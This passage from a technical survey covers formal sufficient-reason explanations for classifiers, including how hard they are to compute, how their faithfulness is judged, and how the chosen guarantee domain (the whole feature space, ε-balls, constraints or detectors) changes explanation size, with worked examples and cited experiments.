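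Images were much harder. The MNIST networks had 15 or 20 hidden neurons and only had to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. Finding an irreducible reason took about 53 seconds on average, or roughly 0.07 seconds for each of the 784 queries, and the reason kept 64% of the pixels, about 500. None of the solvers found a smallest reason for any image within an hour. Later algorithms have reached larger networks, mostly by making irreducible reasons faster to find.

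### Proving that a reason is nearly smallest

Even without computing a smallest reason, one can bound how much larger a given reason is. Bassan and Katz do this with two searches that run in parallel. The first is the deletion algorithm, and the size of its current set is an upper bound on the size of the smallest reason. The second looks for small contrastive sets, which give a lower bound. If the deletion algorithm's current set has 7 features and the lower bound is 5, that set is at most 7/5 = 1.4 times the size of the smallest reason.

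The lower bound starts with the number of necessary features, which are those that can change the class on their own. The queries that find them are quick because all the other features stay fixed. The search then tests the remaining features two at a time to find contrastive pairs, which can change the class together. Every sufficient reason contains at least one member of each contrastive pair, so the bound grows by the size of the smallest set that includes a member of every pair. Finding that set is the minimum vertex cover problem, which is also NP-hard. A fast greedy method finds a cover at most twice as large as the smallest, so half the size of that cover can safely be added to the bound instead.

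For the instance (1, 1, 3) of the example network, the irreducible contrastive sets are the three pairs of features. At least two features are needed to include one from every pair, so the lower bound is 2. The deletion algorithm also returns two features, so its answer is proven smallest without running the hitting-set algorithm. For (4, 1, 3), the contrastive pairs are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. Since x1 is in both, the lower bound is 1. If the deletion algorithm returned {x2, x3}, the ratio would be 2, which correctly indicates that a reason half as long may exist.

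The contrastive sets also reduce the number of features the deletion search has to test. The search must keep every feature that is contrastive on its own, and once it drops one member of a contrastive pair, it must keep the other.

Bassan and Katz tested the method on two networks, each with hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons. One classified MNIST digits and the other classified Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. After an hour per image, the average ratio was 1.61 for the digits and 1.19 for the clothing. On average, the reasons were therefore at most 61% and 19% longer than the smallest, and the true gap may be smaller because the lower bound doesn't count contrastive sets of three or more features. The method probably did better on the test images than it would on typical ones, because Bassan and Katz chose the 100 images in each collection on which the network was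 least confident. On such images, many single pixels can probably change the class, which raises the lower bound. If changing the class takes at least three pixels, the bound from single features and pairs is zero and therefore uninformative. Extending the search to triples would help, but an MNIST image has 80 million of them, compared with about 307,000 pairs.

They also tried counting patches of neighbouring pixels instead of single pixels. Every run then finished within the hour, but the explanations contained many more pixels. Keeping a patch means keeping every pixel in it, so an explanation with few patches can still have many pixels.

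Bassan and colleagues studied a related version of the problem, in which a dataset supplies the values of the free features. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for neural networks can guarantee a reason within any bounded factor of the smallest, even if the dataset contains a single point. The method of Bassan and Katz is compatible with this result because its verifier may need exponential time, and because it reports the ratio it reaches on each image without guaranteeing one in advance.

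### Where the smallest reason is computable

The smallest reason is easy to find for linear models. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, compute smallest reasons for linear classifiers with a reject option. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features and predicts one class if the sum is above an upper threshold and the other class if it is below a lower one. Between the thresholds it abstains, and typically a person decides.

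Suppose the score is 4·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 − 3, each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the upper threshold is 1. The instance (1, 1, 1) scores 5, so the classifier labels it positive. With all features free, the score could fall to −3, which is 4 below the threshold. Fixing x1 at 1 raises this worst case by 4, and fixing x2 or x3 at 1 raises it by 2 each. These gains add up, so taking features in order of gain, largest first, reaches the threshold with the fewest features. Here {x1} is enough. The set {x2, x3} also gains 4 and is irreducible, but sorting never selects it. The method works for any number of features because no k features can gain more than the k with the largest gains. Sorting n features takes about n·log n steps. This method doesn't carry over to neural networks, because what one feature contributes there depends on the values of the others.

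Rejected instances are harder even for linear models, because the explanation must keep the score between the lower and upper thresholds. Fixing a feature may help a lot with one threshold and not at all with the other, so no single order of features is best. Fernandes and Rocha write the task as an integer program with a yes/no variable for each feature and two inequalities. Such programs are NP-hard in general, but these were quick to solve.

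They tested the method on ten datasets and compared it with an earlier method that guarantees only irreducible reasons. For a classifier that separates the digits 3 and 8, the smallest reasons for accepted images had 253 pixels on average, and the earlier method's had 361. For rejected images the averages were 533 and 573, though only three of the 41 images were rejected. The difference was almost zero on datasets with few features, such as the banknote data, where both methods averaged 2.86 out of 4 features for accepted instances. The small reductions reported in 2019 may therefore understate how much shorter the smallest reasons would be on images. One row of the results looks wrong, because the smallest reasons for rejected heart-disease patients average 6.84 features and the irreducible ones 6.61. By definition, the smallest reasons can't have a higher average if both methods explained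 the same patients under the same condition.

The smallest reasons were also faster to compute, taking 23 milliseconds per accepted digit compared with 68 seconds for the earlier method. Most of the difference is the time the earlier method spends calling a linear-programming solver once for every pixel, although a running sum would give the same result for a linear model. The difference therefore doesn't show that finding the fewest features is easier than finding a set from which nothing can be removed.

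A fast check can make smallest reasons practical to compute for tree ensembles, even though the problem is Σ2p-hard. Törnblom and colleagues built a verifier specifically for ensembles and tested it on 21 of them, each with 50 trees and between 7 and 60 features. For trees up to eight levels deep, computing irreducible reasons took a total of 81 seconds with this verifier, compared with 56 hours with a general-purpose solver. They then searched for smallest reasons with an algorithm that goes through the irreducible ones and skips any candidate no shorter than the best so far. It ran 2.7 times as fast as a hitting-set algorithm and 27 times as fast as listing every irreducible reason.

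The algorithm by Törnblom and colleagues can also assign each feature a penalty and return the reason with the lowest total penalty instead of the shortest reason. A hospital could give a high penalty to measurements that only doctors understand, and patients would then receive a longer explanation in more familiar terms. In their experiments, Törnblom and colleagues set every penalty to one because they lacked the domain knowledge to choose other values.

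## Faithfulness: what a proved explanation promises and what it leaves open

Comparing the lengths of two explanations makes sense only if both are equally faithful to the classifier. Researchers use "faithfulness", or "fidelity", for three different properties. The first is sufficiency, which means that the stated condition guarantees the decision. The second is generality, which means that the guarantee applies to many inputs. The third is mechanism, which means that the explanation reflects how the network arrives at its output. An explanation can have one of these properties and lack another.

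### What a proof secures

A proof guarantees that an explanation is sufficient, apart from the rounding errors and solver bugs that affect all verification. Outside formal work, "sufficiency" often means a much weaker test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the measure that DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text classifiers. It is s(x) − s(x^R), where s(x) is the score of the predicted class on a text x, and x^R is the text with only the words in the explanation R kept. Low values indicate sufficiency. This test runs the classifier on one altered input, whereas a sufficient reason has to hold for every input that shares the fixed values. The altered input may also be unlike anything the classifier saw in training, a problem that *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) raises for all tests that delete or mask words.

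Proved explanations can still differ in how general they are. For the point (1, 1, 3) in the example network, the line segment with x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 covers 0% of the feature space, and the block (1 ≤ x1 ≤ 4) and (3 ≤ x3 ≤ 4) covers 19%. Kolárik and colleagues also give the condition x1 + x3 ≥ 4, which covers half of the space and is not a cube because it relates two features. It guarantees class 1 because 6·x1 + 5·x3 is then at least 20, while 4·x2 is at most 16. All three explanations are correct and mention the same two features, so neither a proof nor a feature count distinguishes them.

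### Two networks with the same reasons

Formal explanations give no information about how a network computes its output. The definition of a sufficient reason uses only N(x), the class the network gives to each input x. If two networks give every input the same class, any set of features that is sufficient for one is sufficient for the other.

The example network has a twin of this kind. The original predicts class 2 exactly where 4·x2 > 6·x1 + 5·x3, so a network with no hidden neurons and the score 6·x1 + 5·x3 − 4·x2 classifies every input identically. The two networks compute their scores differently at (1, 1, 3). In the original, the neuron h2 is inactive and the score is 2·x1 + x3 = 5, so small changes to x2 don't affect it. In the twin, the score is 6 + 15 − 4 = 17, and x2 lowers it by 4. Yet both networks have the same three pairs as irreducible sufficient reasons, and two of those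 pairs contain x2.

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* criticises LIME, SHAP and Anchors for ignoring the model's implementation. Formal methods do read the network's weights, but only to establish which outputs are possible. The implementation can still affect which reason an algorithm returns, for instance when a query times out on one network but not on another that computes the same function. That difference comes from how hard the proof was, and it isn't evidence of how the network reaches its decisions.

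Whether this is a defect depends on the question. A rejected applicant who asks whether a different income could have changed the outcome is asking about the function, as is an auditor who asks whether sex alone could reverse a decision. An engineer who wants to know which neurons to repair is asking about the mechanism, and cannot learn that from even a complete list of sufficient reasons.

### Is size the only measure left?

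*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) argues that because the verifier guarantees fidelity, the number of features "becomes the only metric to compare formal abductive explanations", and a smaller explanation is strictly better as long as it remains sufficient. The paper is right that a proved explanation doesn't need a fidelity score, which heuristic methods need because their explanations may be wrong. But the conclusion that size is the only remaining metric follows only if fidelity means sufficiency and nothing else.

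In some settings, smaller reasons are indeed more general. A reason that is a subset of another always covers more. With yes/no features, a reason that fixes k of them covers exactly 1/2ᵏ of the feature space, so the number of fixed features determines the coverage. For images, where every pixel has the same range, fixing fewer pixels leaves more of them free. Boumazouza and colleagues work in this setting.

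When features are of different kinds, a shorter explanation can cover less of the feature space than a longer one. Suppose a lender's classifier approves anyone who lives in district 7 of 100, and also anyone who has both a job and a guarantor. An applicant who meets all three conditions has two irreducible reasons, {district} and {job, guarantor}. The first covers 1% of the feature space and the second covers 25%. By size alone, {district} is the better explanation, although it applies to far fewer people.

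The guarantee domain also affects the size of an explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues let each free pixel move only a small distance from its value in the image, and they average their results over images whose class some such change can alter. For any other image, the empty set is already a sufficient reason. It is the shortest possible explanation and shows that the decision is stable nearby, but it doesn't single out any pixels. Sizes can therefore be compared fairly only when the guarantee domain is the same, as it is in their experiments.

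Kolárik and colleagues take the opposing view that formal explanations have two main qualities, ease of interpretation and generality, which often conflict. They measure generality by volume, by the number of fixed features (a rough guide, in their view), or by checking whether one region contains another. The last check is rigorous but often gives no ranking, because many regions overlap without either containing the other. None of these measures captures a network's mechanism, so the example network and its twin would score the same on all of them.

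### A wider guarantee needs a longer reason

Shrinking the guarantee domain can shorten the smallest sufficient reason but never lengthen it. Let D be a set of inputs that contains the instance v. A set S of features is sufficient over D if N(x) = N(v) for every x in D that agrees with v on S. If D′ is a larger domain that contains D, any set sufficient over D′ is also sufficient over D.

1. Suppose S is sufficient over D′. Any input in D that agrees with v on S is also in D′, so it gets the class N(v). Hence S is sufficient over D.
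2. Let S be a smallest sufficient reason over D′, with k features. By step 1 it is sufficient over D as well, so the smallest reason over D has at most k features.

The duality between reasons and contrastive sets shows intuitively why a guarantee over a larger domain can require more features. Enlarging the domain can only add counterexamples, and each one yields a contrastive set from which every reason must include at least one feature. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example in which the reason for a decision needs all three features when the guarantee covers the whole feature space, but only one when it covers inputs close to the instance.

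Yu and colleagues prove a sharper version, that every irreducible reason over the larger domain contains an irreducible reason over the smaller domain. The deletion algorithm finds such a reason when it starts from the larger domain's reason. Their result generalises one by Gorji and Rubin for yes/no classifiers.

The result does not hold for every irreducible reason an algorithm might return. Suppose the deletion algorithm runs on the instance (4, 2, 1) of the example network, which belongs to class 1, in the order x1, x2, x3. Over the whole feature space it must keep x1, because (0, 2, 1) belongs to class 2. It can then drop x2 and x3, since x1 = 4 is enough, and it returns {x1}. If the domain is restricted to inputs with x1 ≥ 1, that counterexample is excluded and the algorithm drops x1. It then has to keep both other features, because (1, 4, 1) and (1, 2, 0) belong to class 2, and it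 returns {x2, x3}. This explanation is twice as long, although its guarantee covers fewer inputs. The smallest reason is {x1} in both cases, as the theorem allows. Shorter irreducible reasons reported for a smaller domain are therefore a likely outcome but not a guaranteed one.

The number of reasons also does not rise or fall consistently with the size of the domain. Huang and Marques-Silva remark that it never falls as the permitted distance grows, but a counterexample they give for a related claim contradicts this. A classifier that fits their description has two features between 0 and 1 and predicts class 0 when x1 + x2 ≤ 1. For the instance (1, 1), if each feature may fall by at most 0.5, the class can change only if both features change, so {x1} and {x2} are both irreducible reasons. If each may fall by 1, changing either one is enough, so the only irreducible reason is {x1, x2}. The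 larger distance makes the reasons longer but reduces their number from two to one.

A smaller domain can also produce reasons that look perverse. Yu and colleagues describe a majority vote over three yes/no features a, b and c, where the input (1, 1, 0) gives the outcome 1. Over the whole feature space, the only irreducible reason is {a, b}. Suppose that c = 0 occurs only when a and b are both 1. Then {c} is an irreducible reason too, because c = 0 implies that the other two votes are 1. The explanation "because c = 0" is short and correct, yet c = 0 is a vote against the outcome. It is sufficient only because the inputs are restricted, so anyone who takes it to describe how the classifier weighs c will get the direction wrong.

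### Ten pixels or five hundred

The strongest challenge to formal explanations comes from a method that claims to explain the same kind of decision with far fewer pixels. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) trains a separate small network for each image to produce a mask that keeps or discards each pixel. The masked image sets the discarded pixels to zero. Training rewards masks that preserve the predicted class, the full set of output probabilities and the activations inside the classifier, and it penalises large or scattered masks. It also fills the discarded area with random noise and penalises any resulting change of class.

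On MNIST digits, Suhail and colleagues' masks kept about 1 to 2% of the pixels, or roughly 8 to 16 out of 784, without changing the classifier's label or confidence. The abductive explanations shown beside them keep large areas of each digit. Ignatiev and colleagues' irreducible reasons kept about 500 pixels. Suhail and colleagues conclude that their explanations are "sharper, more faithful", but they compare the two methods through pictures and do not report the size or guarantee domain of the abductive explanations.

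The example network shows how both results can be right. For the instance (0, 1, 3), h1 is 3, h2 is 0 and the score is 3. Keeping only x3 and setting the other features to zero gives (0, 0, 3), which has the same activations, score and class. By every test of output and activation in EXP-CAM, x3 alone is therefore a perfect explanation. But it is not a sufficient reason, because (0, 4, 3) has the same x3 and belongs to class 2. The only irreducible reason is {x2, x3}. The low value of x2 contributes nothing to the score at this input, but the decision would not be guaranteed without it.

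Much the same is probably true of the digits. Fixing sixteen pixels leaves 768 free, enough to draw a different digit with a few stray marks on it. A proof over the whole feature space has to show that no such drawing changes the prediction, and that takes many fixed pixels. Zeros and random noise are much easier to rule out, because noise rarely looks like a digit and most of an MNIST image is already black, so setting pixels to zero mainly erases strokes and adds none.

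The abductive explanations are more faithful on sufficiency because they come with a proof, while the masks have only passed tests on a limited set of backgrounds. Suhail and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work. The abductive explanations also do better on generality, but that would change if someone proved a 2% mask sufficient over the same domain. The mask would then be a far more general explanation than the large abductive one, because 98% of the pixels would be free to vary.

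EXP-CAM at least examines the classifier's mechanism, by comparing activations layer by layer and tracing which channels respond most strongly to the masked image. A sufficient reason includes no comparable analysis. The evidence from EXP-CAM is still thin, because for the digits the paper reports that the label and confidence are preserved, but not how closely the activations agree. On larger photographs the output sometimes changes considerably. For a picture of an Entlebucher dog, the classifier's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53 when the mask kept about 5% of the pixels. DeYoung's measure would give this explanation −0.27, a better score than the zero it would give for reproducing the original confidence exactly. If faithfulness means behaving as the classifier did on the original image, a doubling of confidence should count against the mask.

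### How often heuristic explanations fail the check

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) checked explanations of tree ensembles with 50 trees per class. It covered every distinct row of five datasets and checked each explanation over the whole feature space. LIME had to return as many features as an irreducible reason for the same row contained, so its explanations did not fail merely because they were too short. The last two columns compare the average length of Anchors' explanations with that of the irreducible reasons the solver produced by repairing or trimming them.

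| Dataset (features) | Rows | LIME: not sufficient | Anchors: not sufficient | Anchors: length | Irreducible: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (12) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending (9) | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism (15) | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| compas (11) | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| german (21) | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

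Anchors' explanations are short largely because they leave out features needed for the guarantee. On the German credit data, they were a quarter as long as the irreducible reasons, and almost none were sufficient. The two lengths nearly matched only on the lending data, where short reasons exist.

Some counterexamples are inputs that can occur. In a small example on animal classification, the model labels a pit viper a reptile, and Anchors explains this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, but the model labels it an amphibian. The model never uses hair or teeth, so half of the features in the explanation could not have affected the decision.

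Anchors is designed to achieve only a high rate of agreement, but *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) cites a formal analysis that found Anchors' estimates of its own accuracy to be unrealistically high.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods on neural networks: Anchors and SIS, another sampling method that looks for a small sufficient set of pixels. Using 100 images from each of three collections, a verifier proved Anchors' explanations sufficient for 25% of MNIST digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of CIFAR-10 photographs, and SIS's for 22%, 6% and 0%. The test was lenient in one respect, because free pixels could move by only 0.01, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. By the result proved above, an explanation that is not sufficient on this small domain is not sufficient on the whole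 feature space either. Some explanations may have passed regardless of the method, because every set of pixels is sufficient for an image whose class no such change can alter. The verifier is also incomplete, so some explanations it rejected may be sufficient.

SHAP is harder to audit because it returns scores rather than a sufficient set. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* instead compares the scores with each feature's role in the irreducible reasons. For a classifier with four yes/no features, it gives the exact Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, at the input (0, 0, 1, 1). The classifier's table of outputs shows that the irreducible reasons are {x1, x2} and {x2, x4}. Feature x3 is in neither reason but has a Shapley value of 0.083, while x4 is in one of them but has a value of zero. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over many partly fixed inputs, and for x4 the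 increases and decreases cancel.

A heuristic explanation that fails the sufficiency check can still be useful. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) used a less strict test, checking whether Anchors and SHAP pick out the features that occur most often across all the irreducible reasons for a decision. For SHAP, the comparison used the five features with the highest scores. Both methods usually found many of the common features, but in some cases they found none.

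## Which inputs the guarantee covers: everything, nearby inputs, or possible inputs

The tests of heuristic explanations on tree ensembles searched the whole feature space for counterexamples, while those on neural networks searched only close to each image. Some researchers use a third guarantee domain, the inputs that could actually occur. Enlarging the domain can lengthen the smallest sufficient reason but never shorten it.

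### Every input in the feature space

A guarantee over the whole feature space doesn't depend on which inputs the classifier receives. It still holds if someone mistypes a form, a sensor fails or an attacker designs an input to mislead the classifier. But a few unlikely inputs can force extra features into the reason. When x3 = 3, the example network predicts class 1 except on a few inputs with x2 above 3.75. Because of these inputs, every sufficient reason for (1, 1, 3) needs two features. If x2 could never exceed 3.75, {x3} would be enough.

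The problem is worse for images. Almost every point in an image classifier's feature space looks like static, but the classifier still has to give it a class. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) describes a classifier that tells images of 0 from images of 1. Suppose that fixing the values of a set S of pixels guarantees the class "0" for every image of either digit that has those pixel values. S can still fail to be a sufficient reason over the whole feature space, because the other pixels can be filled in to show unrelated digits or parts of a cat, which the classifier may label "1".

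Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, consider it neither necessary nor realistic for the guarantee to cover every input, but this depends on how the explanation is used. A guarantee that leaves out images of static is enough for explaining a digit to a curious user, but not when attacks are expected.

### Nearby inputs and adversarial examples

Huang and Marques-Silva restrict the guarantee to inputs close to the instance v. A set S is sufficient within distance ε if

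for every x in the feature space with ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then N(x) = N(v).

Papers call the irreducible sets of this kind distance-restricted or robust explanations. The distance ‖x − v‖ can be the largest change in any one feature (the ℓ∞ norm), the sum of all the changes (ℓ1) or the number of features that change (ℓ0). Work on images mostly uses ℓ∞, which lets every free pixel change by up to ε at the same time. With ℓ0 and ε equal to the number of features, the distance limit excludes no inputs, so the definition is the same as the ordinary one.

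The definition is closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs within distance ε of v that the classifier puts in a different class from v. A classifier is ε-robust at v if there are no such inputs.

1. S fails to be sufficient within ε exactly when some input within ε of v agrees with v on S and gets another class.
2. Such an input is an adversarial example that leaves S unchanged. So S is sufficient within ε exactly when no adversarial example leaves all of S unchanged.
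3. Every adversarial example leaves the empty set unchanged. So the empty set is sufficient exactly when there are no adversarial examples, that is, when the classifier is ε-robust at v.

Any complete tool that searches for adversarial examples can therefore check a local reason, if it lets the user fix some features. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes this as giving up global validity for a guarantee that off-the-shelf robustness tools can compute. The duality between reasons and contrastive sets also holds for local reasons, because the features that an adversarial example changes form a contrastive set. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that changing k features can alter the class exactly when there is an adversarial example within ℓ0 distance k.

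In the example network, the irreducible reasons for (1, 1, 3) depend on ε. The table lists these reasons when each free feature may move by up to ε within its range of 0 to 4.

| Radius ε | Irreducible sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| up to 1.22 | the empty set |
| 1.22 to 1.89 | {x1}, {x2}, {x3} |
| 1.89 to 2.20 | {x2}, {x3} |
| 2.20 to 2.75 | {x3}, {x1, x2} |
| above 2.75 | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} |

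The thresholds come from the condition for class 2, 4·x2 > 6·x1 + 5·x3. With all features free and ε above 1, the change that most favours class 2 lowers x1 to 0, raises x2 to 1 + ε and lowers x3 to 3 − ε. The network then predicts class 2 when 4·(1 + ε) > 5·(3 − ε), which means ε > 11/9, or about 1.22. Once ε is 3, the ball contains the whole feature space. The network and the instance are the same in every row, but the explanation can contain none of the three features, any one of them or any two.

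### Explanation size and ε in experiments

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues varied ε for an MNIST digit classifier with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons each. The table gives averages per image.

| Radius ε | Pixels kept (of 784) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 59.4 | 53 |
| 0.008 | 87.5 | 63 |
| 0.009 | 119.0 | 82 |
| 0.010 | 153.2 | 95 |
| 0.011 | 187.0 | 102 |
| 0.012 | 219.5 | 110 |

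Raising ε by 71% made the explanations 3.7 times as long, though all the changes covered by the table are too small to see. MNIST images have 256 levels of grey, so if brightness runs from 0 to 1 as usual, a radius of 0.007 is less than two levels and 0.012 is about three. At 0.007, the standard deviation of explanation size across images is 95.6 pixels, well above the mean, so many images probably had very short or empty explanations and a few had long ones.

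Wu and colleagues tried a much wider range of radii on a single image, a handwritten "0", with a fully connected network. Some pixels could take any brightness without changing the predicted class. As the radius fell from 100% of the brightness scale to 10% and then 5%, more pixels dropped out of the explanation, and the remaining pixels roughly traced the shape of the "0". At 1%, no pixels remained in the explanation.

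Explanation sizes from different papers can't be compared by radius alone. Wu and colleagues' explanations of MNIST digits averaged 180.6 pixels at a radius of 5%. Bassan and colleagues' averaged 219.5 pixels, although their radius was only 1.2%. Bassan and colleagues explained a different network and used an incomplete verifier, which can leave surplus pixels in an explanation. Either difference could outweigh the effect of the radius.

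Older papers use the term "abductive explanation" for guarantees over the whole feature space, but Boumazouza and colleagues use it as a synonym for "distance-restricted explanation", which can cause confusion.

### What a short local reason means

A short reason at a small ε may show only that the network is stable near the instance. In *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024) interpret a local reason as an irreducible explanation of why the classifier has no adversarial example when those features stay fixed. This is useful, but it does not tell a user what makes the image a "0". A pixel can be essential to the digit's shape and still be left out of the explanation because changing it by two grey levels has no effect. Retraining the network to be more robust would tend to shrink its explanations, even if it still recognised digits by the same strokes.

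When the ε-ball contains no adversarial example, the explanation is empty. Wu and colleagues say there is then no valid explanation and a larger ε is needed, although for safety the absence of adversarial examples is about the best possible result.

Fragile networks have the opposite problem. Bassan and colleagues cut the radius to 0.001 for CIFAR-10 photographs because they found the CIFAR-10 network "not very robust". On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one brightness level, so the guarantee covers no image other than the original that the ordinary 256-level format can store. Even with this small radius, the explanations still kept an average of 308 of 1,024 pixels when the 1,000-second time limit ran out.

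A ball also poorly represents the changes that happen in practice. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel changes the brightness along its edges by almost the full range, so the moved image lies far outside any of these balls, although a person would hardly notice the move.

### Possible inputs: constraints between features

For tabular data, one can often specify which inputs are impossible. Suppose an insurance form has two yes/no features, "never smoked" and "smokes now", which cannot both be true. The insurer's classifier gives a discount to people who have never smoked and do not smoke now. For a lifelong non-smoker, the only sufficient reason over the whole feature space contains both features. "Never smoked" is not enough alone, because the classifier would deny the discount to an applicant who has never smoked and smokes now. No such applicant can exist, so {never smoked} is sufficient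 if the guarantee covers only possible inputs.

The only change to the verifier's query is an added condition that the counterexample must satisfy the constraints. Gorji and Rubin's *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) gives an example with four university courses, L, K, P and A. The classifier grants an interview to a student who took only P and A. If every combination of courses is allowed, the only reason for the decision is that the student took P and A and did not take L. But P is a prerequisite for A, so every possible student who took A also took P, and the explanation can leave P out.

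Excluding impossible inputs can also create reasons that Cooper and Amgoud call superfluous. Suppose the insurer simplifies its rule and gives the discount to anyone who does not smoke now. Over the whole feature space, the only reason for the discount is {smokes now}, with the value "no". Over the possible inputs, {never smoked} becomes a second irreducible reason, since people who have never smoked do not smoke now. This guarantee is correct, but the classifier does not use that feature.

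They call a reason redundant if another reason covers its cases. In their example, a classifier outputs yes for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. A pregnant woman has two irreducible reasons, {woman} and {pregnant}, but {pregnant} is redundant because {woman} covers every possible person it covers.

The number of surplus reasons can grow exponentially. For example, a classifier with 21 yes/no features might return the value of the last one, which in every possible input is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are 1. If all 21 are 1, the obvious reason for the decision is that the last feature is 1, but any ten of the first 20 also form an irreducible reason, which adds 184,756 more. These extra reasons appear when one uses the constraint to exclude impossible inputs but ignores it when comparing the reasons that remain. Over the whole feature space, where the constraint plays no part,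 the last feature is the only reason, so Cooper and Amgoud's account of the extra reasons as a result of ignoring constraints needs qualification.

### Choosing reasons by coverage

The remedy that Cooper and Amgoud propose is to compare reasons by the possible inputs they cover. One reason is strictly more general than another if it covers all the same possible inputs and at least one more. They define three kinds of explanation, each stricter than the one before:

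- A coverage-based explanation is a sufficient reason over the possible inputs such that no other sufficient reason for the decision is strictly more general.
- A minimal coverage-based explanation is one from which no feature can be dropped without losing that property. This condition is necessary because two features may always take matching values, and listing both then covers the same inputs as listing one.
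- Preferred coverage-based explanations include only one minimal explanation from each group that covers exactly the same inputs.

Under the insurer's simpler rule, {smokes now} covers both former smokers and people who have never smoked, so it replaces {never smoked}. In the 21-feature example, only the last feature remains.

This rule can rank a longer explanation above a shorter one. In the majority vote that Yu and colleagues described, c = 0 occurs only when a and b are both 1, and for the input (1, 1, 0) both {c} and {a, b} are irreducible reasons. {c} covers only that input, while {a, b} also covers (1, 1, 1). The rule therefore selects {a, b} and discards the misleading explanation "because c = 0", which a ranking by length would put first.

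Without constraints, none of this requires extra work. A sufficient reason can cover everything a given one does and more only by dropping some of its features, so every irreducible reason already passes the test. With constraints, a rival reason may use completely different features. Confirming that a reason is coverage-based therefore means ruling out every possible rival, and each rival requires its own search through the possible inputs. Cooper and Amgoud prove that the test is Π2p-complete. Π2p is the counterpart of Σ2p with "yes" and "no" exchanged, so the test is about as hard as deciding whether a reason with at most k features exists. Given an oracle for the test, they can find a coverage-based explanation of a decision on n features with n calls. Their paper contains proofs and small examples but no experiments, so it doesn't show how often surplus reasons occur in real data.

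### Staying on the data distribution

Nobody can write down constraints that separate images of digits from all other images, so one alternative is to have the guarantee cover only the inputs in a dataset. Cooper and Amgoud show that finding an irreducible reason over m stored inputs with n features takes on the order of m·n² steps and requires no verifier or access to the network's weights.

The guarantee then covers only the stored inputs. In their example, a classifier with four yes/no features outputs yes if f1 and f2 are both 1, or if f3 and f4 are both 1. In a sample of six inputs, f2 happens to be 1 whenever f1 is. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), {f1} therefore counts as a sufficient reason, although the classifier outputs no for (1, 0, 0, 0).

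Explanations drawn from a dataset can even contradict each other. A dataset might support the explanations that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young on milk and that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs, but a platypus does both. Two explanations that hold over all possible inputs cannot conflict like this, because the classifier would have to give two different classes to any animal that fitted both.

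A second substitute is a detector, a separate model that accepts inputs resembling the data and rejects the rest. Amir and colleagues call S sufficient with respect to a detector if N assigns the class N(v) to every input that the detector accepts and that agrees with v on S. They prove that the difficulty of explaining the detector then dominates the difficulty of explaining the classifier.

Without a detector, for example, finding an irreducible reason for a decision tree's decision takes polynomial time. Suppose a tree tests only one black-or-white pixel and S leaves that pixel free. S is then sufficient exactly when the detector rejects every completion in which the pixel has the opposite value. If the detector is a neural network, checking this is a verification query about that network, even for a tree this simple. Amir and colleagues show that finding an irreducible reason then becomes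 NP-hard. This weakens the usual claim that decision trees are easy to explain, at least for images, where recognising a realistic input may be harder than classifying it.

They also prove that, assuming P ≠ NP, a classifier and a detector of the same type can be efficiently combined into one model of that type if they are neural networks or decision trees, but not if they are linear classifiers. For neural networks, checking a reason therefore stays in the same complexity class when a detector is added, although the verifier has to handle more neurons.

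The bigger difficulty is that detectors make mistakes. If a detector accepts static, the verifier can find counterexamples in the static, and the explanation grows as it would over the whole feature space. The verifier searches every input the detector accepts, so even a very rare mistake of this kind can affect the result. If the detector rejects a realistic input, the proof does not cover that input, and the classifier may well give it another class.

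### Is any domain neutral?

One objection is that whoever chooses the domain also chooses the explanation. A company could get shorter explanations by choosing a small ε. Units matter too, since a radius of 1 allows age to change by one year if it is recorded in years, but by ten years if it is recorded in decades. Deciding which inputs are possible also requires judgement, since one person might exclude a 16-year-old with a mortgage as impossible while another considers the case merely rare.

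The objection is correct, and it also applies to the whole feature space, which involves assumptions too because someone has to set the range of each feature. In the example network, lowering the upper limit of x2 from 4 to 3.75 was enough to make {x3} a sufficient reason.

The best reply is that a domain does not have to be neutral if it fits a purpose and the explanation states what the domain is. Huang and Marques-Silva say that ε should depend on how much the explanation is meant to cover, or on how much robustness the user wants at that instance. For example, if a camera's noise never exceeds 2% of the brightness scale, 2% is a sensible radius for questions about noise. Wu and colleagues colour each pixel by the radius at which it drops out of the explanation and leave the choice of radius to the user. Izza and colleagues allow a ball to be combined with constraints, so a counterexample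 must be both near the instance and possible.

Leaving out a true constraint is safer than including a false one. If a true constraint is missing, the guarantee also covers some impossible inputs, so the explanation may be longer than necessary, but it remains correct for every real input. A false constraint makes the guarantee exclude inputs that do occur, and the classifier may decide those differently. This is a reason to include only constraints that hold by definition, such as the one about smoking, and to leave out those that merely hold for everyone in the dataset.

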